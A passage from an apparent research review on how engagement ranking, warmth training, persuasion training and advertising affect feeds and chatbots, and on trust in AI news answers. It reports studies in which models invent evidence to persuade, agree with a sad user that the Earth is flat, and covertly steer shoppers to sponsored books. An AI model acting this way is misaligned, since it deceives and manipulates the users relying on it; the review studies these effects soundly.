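This shows that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't show that the hostility comes from engagement ranking. Hostile political posts received no more engagement than other political posts, which seems to conflict with the anger that Milli and colleagues found. This may be because Piccardi and colleagues compared posts that the algorithm had already selected. If the algorithm selects mild posts only when they are unusually interesting, the mild and hostile posts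 it selects will look equally engaging.

Removing the hostile posts also had no measurable effect on how much people used X, although the study was too small to rule out a drop large enough to matter to a business that depends on advertising. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. The six-month experiment, run around the 2024 election, assigned users of X, Facebook and Reddit to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group, and 9,386 people kept the necessary browser extension for at least a week. Taken together, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X.

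Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that all five rankings reduced polarisation, two of them significantly, and suggests that the platforms' own algorithms are polarising by default. But the five results are not fully independent, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group became a little more hostile by chance, all five rankings would appear to help. An effect of 0.03 is also so small that the more useful finding may be that companies could change their rankings considerably and lose only seconds of use.

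### Effects on trust in news

Warmth towards political opponents is different from trust in a source of information, and Gauthier and colleagues do not report trust among their main outcomes. The best evidence on trust comes from an experiment that added news to people's feeds. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025), 3,395 people in France and Germany followed two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turned on notifications. A random half followed reliable, non-partisan news accounts, and the rest followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art.

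The news group answered slightly more questions about current affairs correctly (by 0.12 of a question). They also got better at telling true stories from false ones, because they believed more of the true stories; they did not reject more of the false ones. Their trust in news rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, about twice the effect on knowledge in standardised terms. They did not feel better informed, so the accounts had not given them a false sense of expertise.

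Part of this extra trust seems warranted, since the researchers had picked reputable outlets and participants came to trust those outlets more. But participants also came to trust news and journalists in general more, including those they had not followed, and two reliable accounts are little evidence that the others are reliable.

X's algorithm cut posts from news organisations by 58%, so engagement ranking might lower both knowledge and trust by crowding out news. None of these studies tested that whole sequence. Altay and colleagues added news instead of removing it, on other platforms and in other countries, and drew users' attention to it. One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added news to people's feeds, but taken together the five had no effect on what people knew about the news.

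### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A feed can show only what people have posted, but training a chatbot changes the text it writes. Kleinberg and colleagues compare an online platform to a host who can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision", by which they mean that the platform can choose from an enormous supply of content. The comparison fits a chatbot more literally. A company could train one to write replies that are harder to stop reading than anything a person would post, or to offer the courteous arguments from the other side that were scarce among the tweets Milli and colleagues collected.

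Continuing a chatbot conversation also takes more effort than watching another video in a feed. The user normally has to write something, whereas the next video plays automatically or after a flick of the thumb. Chatbot users therefore have more chances to reconsider and leave, which is one reason not to apply the 31% estimate to chatbots. The difference in effort is smaller when an answer ends with a teaser, because the user only has to type "yes".

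Experiments should detect the effects of a chatbot's training better than those of a feed's ranking. When researchers switch one person to a chronological feed, the posts still come from people who have learned what the algorithm promotes, and the experiment can't measure that influence. When a company gives someone a differently trained chatbot, every reply comes from the new version. The effects of past use may still persist, as they did in the lists of accounts that X users followed. A chatbot's memory might also preserve them, although Kirk and colleagues found that memory mostly made no difference to people's attachment.

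The privacy of chatbot conversations hinders correction more than it hinders research. Other users can object to a misleading public post, but they don't see a chatbot's private replies. But independent researchers have studied feeds by asking volunteers to install browser extensions, and volunteers could share their chats in much the same way. Some teenagers and young adults have already given researchers their complete ChatGPT histories.

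People can miss personalisation in a feed as well as in a chatbot. When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. Feeds and chatbots differ more in what they can be compared with than in how visible their personalisation is. A feed has an obvious alternative in chronological order, but an answer to a question about one's marriage has no unranked version. Researchers have to invent a neutral or critical chatbot for comparison, and in the experiments on sycophancy the results depended heavily on which they chose.

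Social media feeds and chatbots may differ most in what users say they want. Twitter users told Milli and colleagues that they did not value the political tweets the algorithm picked, so surveys could help a platform detect the problem. But people generally rate a chatbot that takes their side as better and more trustworthy than one that challenges them. A company that replaced engagement data with users' opinions might therefore improve its feed but make its chatbot more sycophantic.

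### AI-made video feeds

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, two feeds of short AI-made videos. Sora ran on OpenAI's own model, while Meta worked with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs on the early version of Vibes. Users described a scene, the model produced the clip, and software chose who else would see it. Many people could see each clip and reach the next one without effort, as in any feed. But because a model made the content, as in a chatbot, the company that trained or chose the model could influence the clips before ranking began.

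We can probably learn something from the ranking experiments about how such a feed selects clips, but none of them tested AI-made video. Most of them were about posts on X, and the data behind the 31% estimate date from 2020. Allcott and colleagues note that short videos have become far more popular since then and may now be among the most engaging features of social media.

AI could also make whatever the ranking algorithm favours multiply much faster. A film-maker who sees that a certain kind of video does well needs hours or days to make another, while a user of Vibes or Sora could rework a popular clip in minutes.

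A company could go further and generate clips for one viewer, without waiting for another user to request them. This would combine the feed's effortless next item with the chatbot's ability to make something for one person, which is the easiest way to raise moreishness in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Cost is an obstacle, because a company can pay once to generate a shared clip and show it to a million people, but it would have to pay for the computing behind each of a million personal clips. If the cost falls far enough, viewers would lose the protection that public posts have, because nobody else would see the clip and be able to object.

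## How engagement, warmth and advertising change the accuracy of what AI says

Training a chatbot for engagement might make it less accurate, but few researchers have measured this directly. The closest evidence is how characters that Meta trained for engagement scored on general tests, but those tests used neutral questions. Most other evidence comes from models that were trained to win over an audience, sound warm or change people's minds, or that were told to sell something.

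### Competition for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. They had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and picked one.

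The researchers trained the models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning taught a model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also taught it to predict what each audience member had written about the two messages, which could help it learn why one was preferred. Neither method was designed to reward false statements, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

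GPT-4o then compared new messages with their sources and flagged any that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
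| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. Simulated readers chose the trained model's posts 57.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had made no difference. In a test set of 1,024 articles, disinformation rose from about 17 flagged posts to about 49.

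The paper's other headline figures combine results from different models. The 6.3% gain in sales came from the Llama model trained by rejection fine-tuning, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported alongside it came from the text feedback version. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

Some of the flagged errors are very small. One news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post gave no numbers, and the post from the version trained by rejection fine-tuning gave the right ones. The text feedback version's post gave the death toll as 80, which El and Zou count as disinformation. A newspaper would correct this, but it looks more like rounding than a lie that spreads because it is exciting.

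In the sales task, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned its "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone. The product description doesn't mention silicone, so the claim was unsupported, and it might decide whether someone buys the case.

It is also unclear whether false claims helped the models win. Rejection fine-tuning made Qwen misrepresent products 57% more often, yet its pitches won only 50.1% of contests. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training may simply have favoured vivid, specific messages, and a model with few facts available will sometimes invent details.

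El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. They did not repeat this check for posts or campaign statements. They use "engagement" to mean a simulated reader's choice between two posts, and they did not measure time spent or return visits.

Competition can also affect a model without any training. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose memes to post on a simulated social network. They picked harmful ones about 15 percentage points more often when told they had to hit a target to stay in the game. "Harmful" memes included slurs as well as invented claims about public figures, so the result is only partly about accuracy.

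In tournaments between models, however, those that posted less harmful content finished higher. The researchers had set the rules so that harmful memes usually earned the most points but had a 30% chance of being removed. Whether competition rewards honesty therefore depends partly on how often someone catches a falsehood and how large the penalty is.

### Models trained to sound warm

A company might train its companion app's model to be warm in the hope that users will stay longer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this training makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the new replies.

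The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The average rise was 7.4 points, less than the "+10 to +30" in the paper's abstract. This is still large, because the original models' error rates were only 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

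The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Training on almost any new data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on a broad knowledge test and on mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests as often as before. Their shorter answers explained little of the gap in accuracy. Most importantly, when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed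 about the same or improved.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that warmth is to blame for the loss of accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Across the three tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. They conclude that the loss came mainly from training on conversations that differ from the test questions.

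These results conflict less than they seem to. The cold style is the opposite of warmth rather than a neutral baseline, and being direct and concise may itself improve accuracy, so comparing warm and cold models may exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy. The original replies are also a flawed baseline because they came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model may simply have learned their mistakes. The two teams also trained mostly different models.

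Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth can still do some damage. In a further experiment, they used training examples that resembled the tests, which removed most of the losses in factual accuracy. But uniformly warm training lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure. When they instead matched the tone to the subject, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones where a user might want agreement, one model improved by 20 points and the others lost 6 and 8.

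A company can therefore probably avoid much of the loss of accuracy by teaching a model when to be warm, but a model that is warm about everything is less likely to correct users. These experiments tested style rather than engagement. People in Kirk and colleagues' experiment found a relationship-seeking chatbot more engaging, but neither study of warmth measured whether users stayed longer.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

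*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of how a chatbot's accuracy changes when it tries to persuade people. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. The team measured how far people's opinions moved and used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. This model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

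The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive did. But the facts became less reliable as the most persuasive chatbots supplied more of them. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

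Training for persuasion reduced accuracy less. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, then had a chatbot write at least 12 drafts of each reply and send the highest-scoring one. With the open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 points lower. The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering April update. OpenAI changed the model's training in several undisclosed ways between the August and March versions, so the comparison can't show whether users' approval or any other single factor caused the drop in accuracy.

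The false claims seem to have been a side effect of saying more. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them false, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them false. That is about three times as many true claims as in an average conversation and about seven times as many false ones.

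*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy in small Qwen models trained solely to change a listener's mind. The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The model played the prosecutor and had to convince a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easy to identify. Against a stubborn juror, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. In an 1804 murder case involving a ghost scare, for example, the prosecutor invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

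The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when the researchers asked directly, so not every invention was a deliberate lie. False and distorted evidence was among the tactics most closely associated with convincing the juror. This differs from the British study, perhaps because a simulated juror is easier to fool than a person. Logical arguments also worked, but the training rewarded only the verdict, regardless of the tactics used to win it.

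Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions describing honest tactics, a few examples of honest argument, and a penalty for dishonest tactics during training. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help on its own.

Both studies rewarded a change of belief rather than continued use, and a chatbot can achieve either without the other. But Chai selected its replies in much the same way as the British team did. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of engagement training on accuracy directly. They could repeat the British experiment with a reward model that predicts whether the user will write back, and have fact-checkers count the errors.

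### How ads reach chatbot users

Advertising gives companies a different reason to shape answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first American test in February. The ads were sponsored links at the bottom of the chat, and *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) compared them to Google's early search ads. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with product images. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that these can appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply. Google had already extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

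EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find ads that might match. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that choosing between the candidates involves an auction. This process is separate from the system that writes the answer, so a delay in finding an ad does not hold up the reply.

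OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that Sam Altman has also said the company will not accept money to change what ChatGPT tells people. If the company keeps these promises, a mattress maker can pay for an ad below an answer about back pain but can't pay to change the answer.

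Separating the two systems does not remove every incentive. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and released the one that earned more from ads because it steered more conversations towards products, the answers would change without any advertiser having paid for a particular one. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and it would break the company's promise to base answers on what is most helpful. But Battelle notes that OpenAI has reserved the right to add new ad formats and ways of buying ads.

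Outsiders could check part of the promise. OpenAI lets free users turn off ads if they accept fewer daily messages, so researchers could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. The comparison would show whether ads directly influence answers, but it wouldn't reveal a decision to give everyone a version that talks more about products.

### Whether people notice a sales pitch

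In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if a company dropped the separation. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models from early 2026.

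| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
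| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy scores are low mainly because most people noticed no bias and so scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books. The warning and labels helped people recognise the promotion, but the small drop in how often people chose sponsored books could be due to chance. A warning about a flattering chatbot also had no detectable effect on how much it influenced people.

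The chatbots seldom made things up. They praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader, and gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added caveats about them. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than the praise did. Customers got a lopsided account of their options, but accuracy tests that score individual statements would miss most of this because few of the statements were false.

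The customers were not obviously worse off. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in every group kept the book at about the same rate. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by around 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. But these were popular books costing less than $10, and a slanted description of a loan or a medicine could do more harm.

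ChatGPT's way of showing ads is most like that of the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot was not significantly better, in the statistical sense, at selling those books than the search page, which suggests that keeping sales talk out of the answer matters more than whether ads appear in a chat. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI chooses ads to fit the conversation, whereas the researchers marked books as sponsored at random.

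Other experiments suggest that models will promote products when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* summarises a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle instruction from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests, the most effective of four short requests that users could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. Asking for a table is a good defence, as the title suggests, but users have to suspect a sales pitch before they think to ask for one.

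*LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants often failed to notice personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose them. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore conclude that undisclosed advertising had improved its product.

### When accuracy keeps users

The methods that make chatbots persuasive can also correct false beliefs. Salvi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models wrote persuasive messages in favour of vaccination and against conspiracy theories. The British study helps explain why this can work. Its chatbots changed minds mostly by supplying facts, and four-fifths of their claims were accurate. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. People who hold a false belief may never have talked to someone who patiently answered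 each of their reasons for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots can be informative even when they lean towards the user's view. But chatbots that correct conspiracy theories do so because someone chose a true conclusion for them to defend, and training for engagement doesn't involve choosing one.

A company may still have commercial reasons to value accuracy. OpenAI argues that people use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks because they trust it, so a company that damaged this trust for ad revenue could lose the users it wants to show ads to. In the bookshop experiment, learning about the sponsorship made people who had used a chatbot think less of their choice, but had little effect on those who had used the search page. Subscribers and business customers also pay for work that has to be right, and they now provide far more of OpenAI's revenue than ads do.

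This incentive is strongest when users can discover mistakes. A programmer knows within minutes that the code doesn't run, and a traveller sent to the wrong platform misses the train. People are much less likely to find out that a chatbot left the best book out of its recommendations, or that a comforting answer about a symptom was wrong.

Even when people could discover a model's errors, the company may lose few users if most people don't check. Suppose someone asks a warm model 100 questions and checks ten of the answers at random. If its error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher than the original model's, the average increase in the warmth experiments, the user can expect to find less than one extra mistake. If users also enjoy the conversations more, the less accurate model could easily retain more of them.

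## Effects on trust in AI answers, news and information in general

Most people who get news from chatbots say they trust the answers. Some of this trust is warranted, because the answers have become more accurate, but the remaining errors are hard for readers to spot. Trust in newspapers is low and was falling long before chatbots existed. The evidence that engagement-optimised design affects either kind of trust is uneven, and there is almost none for newspapers.

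### How many people use AI for news and trust it

Researchers working with the Reuters Institute, an Oxford centre for journalism research, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026 (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*). In the six countries surveyed since 2024, the share of people who use AI for news has risen from 3% to 9%. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who asked it factual questions.

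The institute's other large survey, the *Digital News Report 2026*, found much less trust. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of people who used chatbots for news trusted what they read. The two surveys cover different countries and may have worded the question differently. Simon notes that many people have no clear view on whether AI output is trustworthy, so fewer of them would probably say they trust it if the question offered an easy middle option.

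People use AI more for speed and ease than for reliability. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason for using it, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. A user can consider a chatbot less reliable than a newspaper and still ask the chatbot because it is faster.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. Of those surveyed, 13% used chatbots to get news. Six in ten had read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Three in ten said chatbots helped keep them informed, while 5% said the opposite.

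Estimates of how many people get news from AI vary with the survey question. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In August 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and another 16% did so rarely. The later figure of 13% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that use has grown.

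None of these surveys checked whether people trust chatbots' right answers more than their wrong ones, so they don't show whether that trust is warranted. Comparing the share of people who trust chatbots with the share of answers that are correct doesn't show this either. If a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 answers right and a user believes 90 of the 100, she might believe all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, or 80 right answers and all ten wrong ones.

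### The EBU and BBC audit

The best-known audit of chatbots' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages and graded more than 3,000 answers.

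AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. They found serious sourcing errors in 31%, such as a claim credited to an outlet that had not made it, and major inaccuracies in 20%, such as invented details or outdated information. These categories overlap, which means many of the flawed answers did not contain a false statement about the news.

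Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered about the same number of questions. Results had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study, according to the full EBU report.

The graders' results call for some caution because they worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for an audience, though they were also well placed to know what their own reports had said. The age of the results is a bigger limitation, as the assistants have been through several versions since 2025. The EBU still relied on the 45% figure when it called for regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

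### A newer audit with daily questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026. Every day for two weeks, they collected new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and each chatbot answered them with web search on.

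For four of the days, the team also altered some of the English questions so that each contained a false detail. They gave these to four models with a sixth option added, "Insufficient information to answer".

| Model | Correct, ordinary questions | Answers citing a web page | Correct, false detail in question | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
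| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | About 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

On ordinary questions, the best models did far better than chatbots from a few years earlier. A Gemini 3 Flash user would see an error about once in 22 questions, and a GPT-5 user about once in seven. Gemini ranked first in Suzgun and colleagues' audit despite coming last in the EBU's, partly because the EBU penalised poor sourcing while Suzgun and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct.

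People don't normally give a chatbot five options to choose from. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them. About three in ten answers were therefore wrong without options, although the news came from an outlet whose work is easy to find online. The 71% figure is based on a single day and on grading by AI judges, although the judges almost always agreed.

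Most errors arose when the chatbot searched for sources. In 39% of the errors, it failed to find a useful source, and in another 33% it found one on the same subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots gave the 10–12% figure found in English-language sources. This often happened with Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages.

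Readers would struggle to notice such a mistake, because the answer is plausible and links to a real page. Links were also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited a page in nearly every answer but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third. Six models are too few to establish that citations and accuracy are unrelated, but a link is weak evidence that an answer can be trusted.

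### Questions that contain a mistake

GPT-5 correctly answered 19% of the questions that contained a false detail, little better than guessing among six options. One of these questions was about the share of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, that the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53% but credited the figure to a different organisation, so 53% was a wrong answer.

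In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot could both give the figure and correct the source. The multiple-choice format did not allow this, so it may make the models look worse than they are. Suzgun and colleagues also write that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64% of the time, but this is the share it didn't flag. A model can miss a false detail and still find the right answer, as Grok 4 often did.

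Chatbots did much better against well-known propaganda. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one question, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots caught the falsehood, and overall they challenged false claims more often than the four search engines did.

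The two tests' results are compatible. When a government spreads a claim widely, fact-checkers write articles about it that a chatbot can find, but nobody publishes a correction when one user misremembers which think tank produced a number. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, also reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. This matters more than the chatbots' success, because many more people read the summaries.

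*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but the context wrong, in ways that lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### Whether engagement training caused these errors

None of these audits shows that engagement training caused the errors. Failing to find a Hindi article is a fault in a search system, and a company that did not optimise for engagement would have the same problem. The sourcing errors the EBU found look similar.

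Accepting a user's false detail is a better candidate. Suzgun and colleagues call it sycophancy at the level of retrieval, because the chatbot takes the user's version of events as given and looks for material that fits it. An EBU guide to assistants' errors also lists sycophancy, as a form of oversensitivity to how a question is worded. But a model can accept a false premise because it failed to check it, without having learned that agreement pleases people. GPT-5, which many users found cold after GPT-4o, did worst of the four models, so a less flattering tone evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will challenge a mistake.

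Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking a model the same questions before and after it is trained on users' preferences, with the same search tool each time. If the trained version accepted more false details, the training would be responsible. Companies have both versions of their own models, and outsiders could run the test on open models.

### Who gets the blame for an AI error

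Research the BBC published alongside the EBU audit found that people blame news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI summaries. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, argues from a survey that people trust an AI answer only as much as the outlets it cites. On this view, a newspaper's reputation can lead readers to trust text that the newspaper did not write and cannot correct.

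Surveys like these record what people say about blame, but people may react differently when they come across an error, or may never discover it. An experiment could show people an AI answer that misquotes a named newspaper, then show the original article to a random half of them. If trust in the newspaper fell only in that half, discovering the error would be the cause. If trust recovered once people saw that the AI had made the mistake, a prominent correction would help. Nobody seems to have published this experiment with trust in the outlet as the outcome.

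News outlets may be more likely to be left out of AI answers than to be blamed for them. All of Suzgun and colleagues' questions came from BBC articles, but Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers. This may be partly because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site and some AI companies respect that. When a correct answer cites other sources, it gives readers no reason to think better of the BBC.

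### Fewer visits to news sites

AI answers also give people less reason to visit the source. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that produced one. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, and people may not have needed to click anyway.

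Chatbot users report clicking more often than this. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) puts the figure at one in four ChatGPT users. The Decoder reports that only 4% of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original, but the Reuters Institute's own figure for these users is 42%. The 4% may be a share of everyone surveyed, since people who use chatbots for news make up 10% of the sample and 42% of that is about 4%.

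People who use AI for information also told Simon and his colleagues that they now use news sites less, and search engines less still. In a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, news executives expected traffic from Google's search engine to fall by about 43% over three years. The executives have an interest in the subject, and neither their forecast nor the reported drop in use separates AI from the other reasons for visiting fewer sites.

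Fewer visits to news sites could eventually lower people's trust in news, because following reliable accounts slightly raised it. But nobody has tested the effect of taking news away. Luis Jiménez of the EBU argues in Advanced Television's report that AI companies hide the bylines and editorial principles that readers use to judge a newsroom.

### The older decline in trust in news

The *Digital News Report 2026* found that trust in news had fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, while the use of chatbots for news had risen to 10%. Advanced Television contrasts the two trends, but the decline in trust began well before the rise in chatbot use. Gallup found that 72% of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and 32% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

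The timing of the recent fall in trust in news doesn't suggest that chatbots alone caused it either. Trust stayed at 40% in the *Digital News Report* from 2023 to 2025, while chatbot use was growing fast. If people who get news from chatbots accounted for the whole later fall to 37%, about three in ten of them would have had to stop trusting the news within a year. AI summaries reach more people and could have had a wider effect, but there is no evidence yet that they did.

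Americans' habits have changed in a similar way. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that when news breaks, 36% turn first to their preferred news organisation, down from 54% in 2018. Only 1% turn first to a chatbot, so few can have switched directly from news organisations to chatbots. Far more turn first to search engines (28%) or social media (19%).

Newspapers' own use of AI could also damage trust in them. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Only 12% of people in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 67% for news made by humans. If readers find out and object, trust in these newspapers may fall for reasons unrelated to how chatbots are trained.

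### Whether talk of fakes makes people doubt true stories

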